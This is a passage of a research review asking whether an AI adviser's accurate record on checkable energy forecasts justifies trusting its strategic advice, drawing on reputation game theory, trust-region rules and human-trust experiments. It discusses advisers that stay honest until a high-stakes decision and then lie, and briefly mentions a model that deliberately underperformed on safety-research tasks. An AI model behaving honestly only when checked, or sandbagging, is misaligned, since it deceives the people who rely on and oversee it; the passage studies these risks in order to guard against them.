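Approval may matter less if a model can learn good judgment from tasks with known answers. Breaking a problem into parts, noticing contradictions and revising a first guess all help in mathematics, and they should also help with energy policy. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the suggestion that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will produce skills that generalise to uncheckable ones.

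Skills carry over between different checkable tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks scored by hidden tests. The model's scores rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside benchmarks. On one benchmark of hours-long projects, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. But all six benchmarks tested programming, and the improvements came from behaviour that the training had rewarded.

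Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested what happens when training moves from checkable to open-ended work. They trained several copies of the same small language model, each on 5,000 questions or requests, and varied only the subject matter and the grader. They then tested each copy on mathematics problems and on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's.

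| Training | Mathematics problems solved | AlpacaEval comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond predicting text | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, graded for correctness | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, graded for correctness | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics, graded by a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Open-ended requests, graded by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics alone raised the open-ended score from 4.3% to 29.9%, so some of what the model learned helped with other tasks. Part of the gain may just come from a raw model learning to answer requests properly. More checkable training seemed to add little. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, won only 30.3% of its comparisons. Models trained on open-ended requests did about twice as well. A larger model showed the same pattern, scoring 35.6% after mathematics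 training and 63.6% after training on open-ended requests.

The last row of the table shows that rewarding approval can teach more than showmanship. That model was trained without an answer key, yet it solved almost as many mathematics problems as the one graded for correctness. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct and well-reasoned answers. When people prefer correct answers, a model trained to please them will often become more accurate. Rewarding approval is a problem only on tasks where the answers people prefer differ from the correct ones.

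The experiment can't show whether strategy is such a task, because AlpacaEval also measures approval, and a persuasive wrong answer could win its comparison. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When the researchers switched the judge to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the mathematics-trained model's score fell from 29.9% to 8.9% and the best model's from 61.2% to 21.9%, though their order stayed the same. The models were also far smaller than those a government would consult, and larger models may apply more of what they learn on one kind of task to another.

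Bowkis and colleagues do not take models' good writing as evidence that training on mathematics improves writing. They argue that people can usually recognise good writing, so models could have learned it from reliable human feedback instead. For tasks that people judge badly, they hope for better methods of oversight, though they doubt that the existing ones are sufficient. They also hope to train models on related tasks that people can score, which they call training proxies.

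For the minister's AI adviser, a natural proxy would be forecasting electricity demand and construction costs a year ahead. The company could train the adviser on thousands of such questions and hope that its advice on reactors also improved. But the company would need a reliable way to grade advice on reactors to check for that improvement, and if it had one, it could have used those grades to train the adviser from the start.

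## Why an adviser might be honest only when checked

An AI adviser trained on approval can end up accurate about gas storage and wrong about reactors without intending to deceive. An adviser whose aims differ from the minister's could produce the same pattern on purpose. Since the 1980s economists have studied such advisers, mostly with human advisers in mind, by treating advice as a game in which the adviser decides what to say, the client decides how much to believe, and each considers what the other is likely to do. This research bears on the third premise of the argument for trusting the record, that the adviser behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers.

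### A friend or an enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the client wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy would also claim to be a friend, so an adviser can become credible only by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. At some point, an enemy may benefit from using that reputation to deceive the client.

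In a simplified example, the minister makes a small decision this year and a large one next year. Each decision has two options, equally likely to be right, and the adviser knows which one is right. The minister gains 1 point for choosing correctly on the small decision and 10 on the large one, and loses the same amount for choosing wrongly. The adviser may be an enemy, who gains whatever the minister loses, but the minister thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend, who always tells the truth. The minister will learn the right answer to the small decision before making the large one.

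The large decision comes last, so an enemy has no further reason to protect its reputation and will lie. A minister who still thinks the adviser is 80% likely to be a friend should follow the advice anyway, because the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, while guessing gains nothing on average.

An enemy that lies about the small decision gains 1 point but gives itself away, since a friend never lies. The minister then ignores it and guesses on the large decision, which is worth 0 to the enemy on average. The enemy can therefore expect:

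- 1 + 0 = 1 point if it lies at once
- −1 + 10 = 9 points if it tells the truth first and lies later

So the enemy tells the truth about the small decision, just as a friend would. By Bayes' theorem, the minister's confidence after a correct answer is

P(friend | correct) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

The minister has checked the answer and found it right, but has learned nothing about whose side the adviser is on.

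The adviser is still worth consulting. A friend brings the minister 11 points in total and an enemy takes away 9, for an average gain of 7. The minister would do better if enemies were impatient and lied at once. The minister would then lose only 1 point before catching an enemy, and a correct answer would prove that the adviser was a friend. The average gain would be 8.6, so an enemy's early honesty lowers it by 1.6 points.

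A more suspicious minister learns slightly more. Suppose he starts out 40% confident that the adviser is a friend. If enemies always told the truth at first, a correct answer would leave his confidence at 40%. He wouldn't rely on the adviser for the large decision, so an enemy would gain nothing from early honesty. But if enemies always lied at first, a correct answer would prove friendship, and an enemy would want to give one. These incentives balance when an enemy tells the truth two-thirds of the time. A correct answer then raises the minister's confidence from 40% to 50%, the point where following the advice on the large decision is no better than guessing.

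### How fast the stakes rise

The enemy in the example waits because the large decision matters more than twice as much as the small one. If both were worth 1 point, lying immediately would earn it 1 point and waiting would earn it −1 + 1 = 0, so it would lie and the minister would catch it.

The longer an enemy builds a truthful record, the more it gives up. If it answers 40 small questions truthfully, it gives up 40 points, so waiting is worthwhile only if the last decision is worth more than 41 of the small ones. A twenty-year reactor programme is surely worth more than 41 forecasts of gas storage. The calculation also depends on the enemy disliking having to help with gas storage. A company that only wants to sell reactors doesn't care how much gas is in storage, so its adviser loses nothing by being truthful about it, just as an oracle with political aims would have lost nothing by telling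 Croesus what was in his pot.

In this example one wrong answer exposes the enemy, but the minister's adviser got four of forty questions wrong. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a later version of the game by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in which even a friend has imperfect information. An enemy can then lie occasionally and pass it off as an honest mistake.

People often start small with an unfamiliar partner. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse a related game in which the party with the hidden bias receives the advice instead of giving it. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement raises the stakes at a pace that leaves the biased party indifferent between cooperating and betraying. Some biased parties then betray at each step, so a party that keeps cooperating earns a better reputation.

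In the minister's example, the jump from 1 to 10 is far too steep to expose an enemy. Suppose he put three decisions in between, so that the five were worth 1, 1.8, 3.2, 5.6 and 10 points. Each would be worth less than twice the one before, so an enemy that waited could gain at most 0.8 points, compared with 1 for lying immediately. It would therefore lie about the smallest decision and expose itself. But this works only if the minister learns the truth about each decision before making the next. Few energy policy decisions are much more important than a monthly forecast and still have prompt, clear answers.

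### What people do when they can lie

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had people play a game much like Sobel's. The fifth of its twenty rounds counted more than the others. In each round, a sender gave a receiver a message about a fact only the sender knew, and the receiver learned afterwards whether the message was true. Benevolent senders always told the truth, while malevolent ones had aims opposed to the receiver's.

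About a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, which earned them more than any other strategy observed. Most receivers showed no caution in the fifth round if they had not yet caught a lie. In the main version, only one sender in five was benevolent, so a sender who had told the truth four times was about as likely to lie next as to be honest. The results fit a version of the theory in which three-quarters of people reason only roughly about the other side, but not the standard version, which assumes that everyone reasons perfectly.

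Receivers in that experiment could eventually check everything. In Tergiman and Villeval's *The Way People Lie in Markets* (2020), participants acting as experts made announcements to investors, who could later detect some lies but could not prove others. When the experts could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. Investors would therefore have been wrong to take the drop in detectable lies as a sign of growing honesty.

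It is less clear that an AI adviser would behave this way. Sobel's enemy has a fixed aim, remembers what it is doing and looks ahead to the large decision. An AI model may have none of these traits. Its aims may vary with the wording of a question, and a model without stable aims can't carry out a plan to lie next year. It also may not remember last month's conversation, and the company may replace it before the minister asks about reactors.

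But an AI adviser could be honest only on checkable questions without planning to be. It would only need to respond differently to questions that look checkable, much as GPT-6 Astra did worse work on tasks framed as safety research.

A client can try to hide which tasks are tests. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) mentions a 2024 model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen in which the client simulates tasks so that the AI can't tell them from real ones. The minister could disguise a test on gas storage or reactor programmes this way, but he would have no correct answer for grading the reactor test.

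### When an honest adviser distorts its advice

Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning adviser dishonest. Morris imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she tells a policymaker so, he will think it more likely that she is racist and take her less seriously on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong, even if she cares only about good policy, because she wants him to listen to her in future.

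The untrustworthy adviser in this model is biased in one known direction, whereas Sobel's enemy wants the client to be wrong about everything. Suppose the minister thinks there is an 80% chance that an adviser is neutral and a 20% chance that it secretly works for the reactor industry. The adviser's evidence points to the right answer 75% of the time. A neutral adviser reports what the evidence suggests, and a biased one always recommends building. Morris's formulas then give the following results:

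| Advice | What events later show | Minister's confidence that the adviser is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 80% |
| Build | Building was right | 75% |
| Build | Building was wrong | 50% |
| Don't build | Either | 100% |

A neutral adviser that recommends building loses credibility even when events prove it right. A biased adviser gives that advice more often, so the advice is evidence of bias, and being right restores only part of the lost credibility.

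If later decisions matter enough to the neutral adviser compared with the present one, its advice on the present one becomes worthless, because it has too much reason to say whatever looks unbiased. Morris finds that this is certain to happen only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so the problem is worst for the small, early questions that make up a track record. A biased adviser may answer these questions more honestly than later ones, while a neutral one may answer them less honestly.

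Concern for reputation also has benefits in this model. It can make a biased adviser moderate its advice, and it lets the client learn something about whom to trust. Morris concludes that the overall effect may be good or bad, depending on how much each decision matters and how well informed the adviser is.

The problem arises partly because the adviser can't prove what evidence it had. An AI adviser may have an advantage, since a company can keep a record of the documents a model read, and the minister can show them to somebody else. A model may also have no interest in influencing later decisions. But its developer wants to keep customers and may train the model to avoid recommendations that make it look partisan, which would distort the advice even if the model didn't care about its own reputation.

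### Why experts don't admit ignorance

When Daryl Morey, who later became a basketball executive, applied for a job at the consulting firm McKinsey, his interviewers told him he didn't sound certain enough. He said he wasn't certain, and they replied that clients were paying $500,000 a year, so he had to be sure. Backus and Little (2018) quote the story in *I Don't Know* and ask what a client could check that would make experts admit ignorance. The question matters a lot for strategic advice, where the most accurate answer may be that nobody can know.

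In the model, an expert is either competent or incompetent, and a question is either answerable or unanswerable. Competent experts learn the answer to any answerable question and recognise the unanswerable ones. Incompetent experts learn nothing and can't tell which questions are answerable. In the simplest version, experts care only about looking competent.

Suppose half of all experts are competent, 30% of questions are answerable and the right answer is "yes" 60% of the time. The client later learns the right answer but not whether anyone could have known it in advance. If experts were honest, one who said "I don't know" would be either incompetent or a competent expert facing an unanswerable question, and the client would put the chance of competence at 41%. An expert who guessed "yes" would be right 60% of the time, and the client would then be certain the expert was competent. A wrong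 guess would show only that the expert didn't know, so the client's estimate would still be 41%. Guessing therefore raises the client's average estimate from 41% to 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 41% = 76%, so experts who don't know the answer will guess.

Backus and Little argue that a client can't credibly deter guessing by threatening to treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. A competent expert with an unanswerable question has the same information about the answer as an incompetent one and faces the same choice, so the client has no good reason to think that only incompetent experts guess. The argument assumes that experts in equivalent positions behave alike. Without that assumption, checking outcomes can sometimes produce honesty, although Backus and Little consider such cases fragile.

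The incentives change if the client also learns whether the question was answerable. A competent expert who recognises an unanswerable question can safely say so, because the check will confirm it, while a guess would look like bluffing. An incompetent expert takes a risk either way. If they say "I don't know", they do themselves no harm if the question proves unanswerable, and the client's estimate of their competence averages 0.7 × 50% = 35%. Guessing "yes" helps only if the question was answerable and the guess was right, which gives an average of 0.3 × 60% = 18%, so incompetent experts admit ignorance too.

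Checking whether a question can be answered isn't quite enough. Experts who care only about looking competent would have no reason to tell the client the answers they know. The client must also check outcomes, or the experts must care at least slightly about whether the client makes a good decision.

Economics journals already use a check of this kind. Referees often focus more on whether a study's data and methods could have answered its question than on the answer itself. Backus and Little suggest that organisations should have experts manage other experts, because they can judge whether a question is answerable better than an executive can. The minister could also ask energy economists whether any existing evidence could support the adviser's confidence in a twenty-year forecast. They could reply within weeks, without making the forecast themselves.

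The minister's forty monthly questions may have discouraged the adviser from admitting ignorance. An adviser that mostly faces answerable questions looks bad whenever it declines to answer one. If 70% of questions in the example were answerable, an incompetent expert would earn an average of only 15% by saying "I don't know" and 42% by guessing. Incompetent experts would therefore bluff, while competent ones would still admit ignorance when they had to.

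For an AI system, the reward in training may take the place of reputation. Grading against an answer key rewards lucky guesses but never "I don't know". In the model of experts, competent advisers also recognise unanswerable questions, but an AI system could be excellent at monthly forecasts and still fail to notice that its evidence is useless over twenty years. It would then give a confident answer in good faith, and the threat of a later check would not make it more cautious.

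### Trusting moderate advice

Dworczak and Smolin don't try to make the adviser honest. They ask how a client should use advice that may come from a misaligned adviser. With a known probability α, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports its estimate. Otherwise it may say anything, and the client prepares for the worst by assuming that it will do as much harm as it can. The client looks for the rule with the highest guaranteed average payoff:

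α × (payoff with honest advice) + (1 − α) × (payoff with the most harmful advice)

Every optimal rule is provably equivalent to having a "trust region", a set of reports that the client takes at face value. If a report falls outside this region, the client acts as if the adviser had reported the closest belief inside it, meaning the one the client would lose least by acting on if the original report were true.

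When there are only two possibilities, such as a programme being wise or unwise, the trust region is a range of probabilities. Suppose the minister starts at 50% and can build any amount of nuclear capacity, with losses that grow with the square of the error. An honest adviser's estimates would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Dworczak and Smolin's equations then give these ranges:

| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports the minister takes at face value |
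|---|---|
| 50% or less | None; he stays at 50% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |
| 100% | All |

If the adviser is 80% likely to be aligned and reports a 60% chance that the programme is wise, the minister should believe 60%. If it reports 95%, he should act as if it had said 67%.

A misaligned adviser tries to push the minister as far as possible in the wrong direction. It gives a very favourable report when it thinks the programme is probably unwise, and a very unfavourable one when it thinks the programme is probably wise. It gains less from a moderate report, so only aligned advisers send moderate reports, and the minister can believe those reports.

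Extreme reports come from both kinds of adviser. If each adviser has an 80% chance of being aligned, then in 1,000 cases about 261 reports above 67% would come from aligned advisers, whose estimates average 84%. Another 100 would come from misaligned advisers, who privately put the probability at 25% on average. Across all 361 cases, the advisers' private estimates average 67%, which is the probability the minister should act on. If he reacted more strongly to extreme reports, misaligned advisers could do more damage.

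If an adviser is no more than 50% likely to be aligned, its advice on a question with two possible answers becomes useless. Suppose the adviser always knows the answer and tells the truth if it is aligned. At exactly 50%, a misaligned adviser always says the opposite, so the minister is as likely to hear "wise" about a bad programme as about a good one. Below 50%, a misaligned adviser can produce the same result by sometimes telling the truth.

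With more possible answers, even an untrustworthy adviser can be useful. If five sites are equally likely to be the best place for a reactor, an adviser that knows the answer and is only 30% likely to be aligned will name the right one at least 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In general, when there are *N* possibilities, the probability of alignment needed for the advice to be useful can be as low as 1/*N*.

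When there are only two possible actions, the minister should generally either follow the adviser completely or ignore it completely. Suppose he must decide whether to build. Building gains 3 points if the programme is wise and loses 1 if it is unwise, and the two are equally likely. Without advice he should build, for an average gain of 1 point. If he follows an adviser that knows the answer and is 80% likely to be aligned, he is guaranteed an average of 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1 points, so he should follow it. If the adviser is less than 75% likely to be aligned, he should ignore it.

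Dworczak and Smolin recommend fixing such rules in advance instead of deciding case by case how far to trust an AI. Their example is a radiology system that estimates how likely a growth is to be cancerous. Doctors would use its moderate estimates as reported, but would treat a nearly certain result only as strong evidence and seek confirmation from further tests or another doctor.

The worst-case guarantee holds whatever the misaligned adviser says and for whatever reason, so it doesn't assume that the adviser has stable aims or a long-term plan, which an AI may lack. It therefore also covers honest mistakes, but only if the minister counts them when estimating α. An adviser that means well but is badly overconfident about reactors doesn't report what its evidence supports, so it counts as misaligned for this purpose.

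The minister still needs a value for α, which is an input to the model. That value may also differ between subjects, and is perhaps high for gas storage and much lower for reactors. The minister can't infer the value for reactors from the 36 correct answers, because a patient enemy would have given the same answers.

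## Whether people carry trust from one task to another

A minister who works through the probabilities will treat 36 correct answers about gas and electricity as limited evidence about reactors. Most people don't reason this way, and researchers have run experiments to see how far people trust an AI system on one task after it succeeds or fails at another.

### One assistant, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the most direct test. The researchers recruited 240 American adults online and gave each the same AI assistant for three unrelated tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was simulated, using answers the researchers had prepared, and was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants didn't know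 these figures, and they did the tasks in different orders.

Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 rounds in all. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. They also gave an estimate at the start of each new task, before seeing the assistant attempt it.

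Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions thinking the assistant is right 85% of the time, and another finishes the grammar questions thinking it is right 45% of the time. When both move on to travel planning, their first estimates will be about 12 to 17 points apart, though neither has seen the assistant plan a trip.

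Some of this link could come from temperament, since a person who is optimistic about AI will give high estimates on every task. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation gave starting estimates about 8 points higher. But the order of the tasks was random, and the assistant's real accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, which temperament can't explain. This effect seems to have worked through people's impressions, because real accuracy added nothing to the prediction once the analysis included a participant's own estimate.

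The estimates mattered because they guided behaviour. The more accurate participants thought the assistant was, the more often they let it answer for them.

### When carry-over is a mistake

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational. That standard is too strict, because the same AI system does both tasks, and its performance on one can be evidence of its general quality. Similarly, an employer who finds that a new employee can't spell has some reason to check their arithmetic too.

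The right amount of trust to carry over depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated. With the minister's original starting probabilities, expected accuracy rose half as much on twenty-year questions as on monthly ones, so the right carry-over was 5 points in 10. When local skill started out nine times as likely as broad skill, it was 1 point in 10. A person who always carries over 3 or 4 points is too cautious in the first case and too trusting in the second. The participants had no information about how the assistant's skills were related, so it is hard to say their carry-over was wrong.

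Their slowness to correct it is easier to criticise. Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' theorem required. Suppose someone begins the grammar task expecting 80% accuracy and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed answers. The assistant's true accuracy is 30%, and it gets three of the first ten questions right. By Bayes' theorem, the person's estimate should fall to 55%. If it moves only half as far, it falls to about 68%.

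Feedback at least moved the participants' estimates closer to the truth. The minister will get no feedback on the reactor question before he decides, so he will act on his initial estimate.

### Which answers people generalise from

People don't generalise from everything they see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 pairs of estimates on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

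For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom didn't raise their confidence in the model's arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues showed people a single answer from an unnamed model. In the experiment where trust carried over between grammar and travel planning, participants watched one assistant answer ten questions in a row, which may have given them a general impression of it that a single answer would not.

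When people did generalise, they relied on how related or how difficult the questions seemed. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry lowered their confidence about metabolism. People were also more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% versus 32%, according to a statistical model of the responses). If an AI failed an easy question about colours, people doubted that it could handle difficult chemistry, but a correct answer about colours didn't reassure them.

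These rules are sensible for judging a person, but they can fail for an AI model. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions some football players had swapped. People concluded that it could solve an almost identical problem, but it got that problem wrong. The minister would see gas storage and reactors as energy questions, so people would probably generalise from one to the other.

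Vafa and colleagues also calculated how well people's expectations would match the actual performance of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, the match was best for GPT-4, the most capable model they tested. When the penalty for errors was so high that people should use a model only if they were 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last. The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

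But the differences in the high-stakes case were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest at 0.392. In this case the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and people would have put either model's chance of answering those correctly at a little above 60%. The calculation is therefore better evidence that people can't predict where a model will fail than that better models make their predictions much worse.

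### Judging a model by whether it agrees

People who can't check a model's answers may compare them with their own opinions. Lu and Yin (2021) tested this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* by asking people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again.

In the first experiment, 301 people made twenty predictions of a kind people usually feel sure about. After each one they saw a model's prediction, but they never learned which was right. Depending on the group, the model agreed with most people's views on 40%, 70% or 100% of the questions. The researchers kept all three models equally accurate by making the two that agreed less often differ from people's wrong answers as often as from their right ones.

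Everyone then made ten harder predictions, on which all the models gave identical advice. People who had seen the most agreeable model were significantly more likely than people who had seen the least agreeable one to switch from their own answer to the model's. They also thought the model was more accurate and competent, and they followed it more even when it was wrong.

In a second experiment, 466 people were also told, after the first twenty questions, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. This accuracy figure then influenced how far people followed the model, while earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect.

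Publishing a model's record has a benefit, since it stopped people from rewarding a model for sharing their views. But the record also affected trust on the ten harder questions, where the models again gave identical advice. People who had seen the 80% figure trusted that advice more than people who had seen 50%. They had applied a score from questions that most people find easy to questions that most people find hard, though nothing they had seen showed that the model's accuracy would stay the same.

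The effect of agreement is less certain than that of accuracy. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, and arranged for an algorithm to agree with them on one, five or nine of ten difficult cases. Agreement had little effect on how much they relied on the algorithm later. It made them more confident in their predictions only if they had received no feedback on the outcomes. The participants knew that the algorithm was well calibrated and saw its probabilities, so they had less need to judge it by agreement. They were also unsure of their own answers on the difficult cases, which made agreement a weaker sign of the algorithm's quality.

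Political leaders usually have firm opinions on strategy, which is closer to the situation in Lu and Yin's first experiment. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people were more willing to trust and act on an AI's moral verdict when it matched what they already believed. A minister who favours reactors may therefore trust an AI adviser because it recommends them, regardless of its record on gas storage.

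### Managers and the Nvidia share price

Experienced managers can also misplace their trust. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some then discussed it with peers, others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their old ones. The managers who talked to each other became more cautious and more accurate.

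The question was very easy to check, because anyone can look up a share price, but the managers had to finish their forecasts before the answer was known. Checking would have protected the managers only if they had already tested ChatGPT on share prices, or could learn from this result before the next forecast.

The experiment covered one share over one period, and the optimists would have looked right if Nvidia's price had soared. But Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found a similar fault in language models' own forecasts of share returns. The models expected recent trends to continue for too long, were too optimistic on average and gave ranges that were too narrow. The managers may have absorbed these errors. AI forecasters have improved a lot since then, so a repeat of the experiment might turn out differently. The experiment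 also doesn't show whether the managers trusted ChatGPT on share prices because it had been useful to them elsewhere, so it isn't a direct test of whether trust carries over.

### Distrust spreads too

People also generalise from failures, sometimes to unrelated systems, which may reduce the danger that the minister will trust AI too much. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In a 2025 study by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. People generalised less when the wrongdoer was human.

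Older research on "algorithm aversion" found that people may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a few mistakes, even if it still outperforms the alternative. This is hard to reconcile with the slow updating in the three-task experiment. People may react strongly to a surprising error and weakly to a steady run of results, but the two lines of research used different tasks and measures.

This kind of distrust offers limited protection because it arises only after a visible failure. The adviser's four misses in forty questions might make the minister doubt its view of reactors, but an adviser with no misses would give him no such warning. Distrust that spreads between tasks is also inaccurate. A minister who rejects good advice on reactors because the adviser was wrong about gas storage is also making the mistake of judging one kind of advice by the adviser's record on another.

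People are also more cautious about AI advice when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. People who only evaluated advice rated AI and human advice about equally, but people who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred human advice. A minister about to sign a contract for ten reactors might therefore prefer an engineer's advice to an AI's.

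The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance. The association recommends AI for "future planning". A twenty-year programme is one of the most consequential decisions a minister makes, but it may feel distant because most of its results will arrive after he has left office, so he could be least cautious about the AI advice he is least able to check.

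### Advice on right and wrong

Moral questions resemble strategic judgments in that people can't look up the right answer afterwards. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether an AI's earlier performance affects how far people follow its moral advice.

Researchers told 490 people in Britain that they were helping to test a system called AdviceAI. Participants asked it about everyday problems. It gave half the participants sensible answers and the other half absurd ones. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it told them to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. AdviceAI then advised each participant on a moral dilemma they had already considered. In one of these dilemmas, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and discovers he could get $300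 online.

Participants rated the absurd adviser as much less trustworthy and said they were less willing to follow it. But when they reconsidered the dilemma, its advice changed their answers about as much as the sensible adviser's did. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect of past performance, though the absurd adviser was estimated to be slightly more persuasive.

A further experiment with 663 people varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for selling to the higher bidder. Advice that summarised the dilemma but gave no reasons was as persuasive as advice with good reasons. When AdviceAI argued that laptops become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale, people moved about 7 points away from selling on a 100-point scale. Landes and colleagues think people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if they notice nothing obviously wrong.

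This counts against both views of partial checking. On the rival view, a minister whose adviser had no record would have been more suspicious of its advice on reactors. These participants had good reason to be suspicious and said they were, but they followed the advice anyway. On the protective view, early failures should have warned them off. A modern AI system's strategy paper will rarely contain a warning sign as obvious as a fortune-telling squirrel, so checking whether the paper seems good enough will seldom stop a minister from following it.

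Other studies of moral advice also find that what people say about an adviser poorly predicts what they do. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisers more but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, according to the 2026 summary. However, seeing that advice is good can affect people's choices. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the share of ethical dilemmas on which people preferred the AI's advice rose from 27% to 47% once its high quality was evident. The share was 54% when people didn't know which advice came from the AI, so some aversion to AI advice remained.

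The laptop dilemma had low stakes, and participants had no personal interest in the outcome. A person might follow a doubtful adviser about somebody else's laptop but not about their own country's electricity supply.

### A trial with people who lead others

A trial at the University of Stavanger in Norway is closer to the minister's case. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, recruited people with at least a year's experience of leading others and gave them three management problems. Half received helpful AI advice on the first two problems, and the other half received none. Everyone then received the same misleading advice on the third.

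The first problem was to value a warehouse. The seller suggested $5.2 million, but recent sales of similar buildings implied about $4.4 million. The second was to estimate the chance that a job candidate who had passed a test was exceptional. That chance is only about 16%, because exceptional candidates are rare. On both problems, the AI advice warned against a common error and worked through the arithmetic.

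In the third problem, a company has spent $90 million on an AI model and needs another $10 million to launch it. A competitor already sells a better and cheaper one, and forecasts suggest the launch would lose money. The AI recommends launching anyway, to protect the money already spent. It uses the same format as the earlier advice, including a warning about bias, but the supposed bias is now reluctance to accept a loss by stopping. If leaders who had received the two pieces of good advice moved further towards this recommendation than those who had not, that would be evidence of harmful carry-over.

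The trial finished in November 2026, but its registry entry listed no results as of 6 November. The results may be inconclusive. Rønning aimed for at least 200 eligible leaders and got 102, of whom 53 were in the group with earlier advice. A trial of that size could easily miss a moderate effect, and according to the registration, a null result would not rule out an effect. The group with earlier advice had also practised revising answers after reading AI advice, so a difference between the groups could come partly from practice.

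### From the laboratory to the cabinet room

Even clear results from Stavanger would come from conditions very different from a minister's. A minister may consult the same adviser for years and then make a decision that no later minister can fully reverse. The participants spent a single session on imaginary cases and lost nothing if they chose badly, though those in the experiment with three tasks could earn a bonus of up to £3. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, notes that most evidence on moral advice from AI comes from single encounters in laboratories.

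These differences could make ministers more or less likely to carry trust from one task to another. Ministers have officials to examine the advice, opponents eager to find mistakes in it, and months to think. Fear of a disaster may also make them careful. But 36 correct answers out of 40 over more than three years could impress them more than ten answers seen in a few minutes. Ministers are also busy, and officials who use the same AI system may repeat its advice instead of testing it. A leader can also ignore people who disagree, as Croesus could.

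Researchers could measure how much trust officials carry over from monthly questions to strategic advice without knowing whether any reactor programme is wise. They could give all the officials the same strategic recommendation, show a randomly chosen half the adviser's record on monthly questions, and see how much further that half moved towards the recommendation. To judge whether the officials carried over too much trust, the researchers would still need evidence of how good the strategic advice was.

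## Ways to test advice before its outcome is known

A minister who must decide about reactors in 2026 can't wait until 2046 to learn whether an AI adviser was right. He can sooner check something related to the advice, such as how the first years of a programme are going or whether the adviser's answers contradict each other. Researchers have developed several such methods, and each works only to the extent that what people can check is connected to what they want to know.

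### Early signs of a late outcome

Researchers testing a cancer drug often measure patients' tumours, because it takes years to find out how long the patients live. An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one estimate of a long-term effect.

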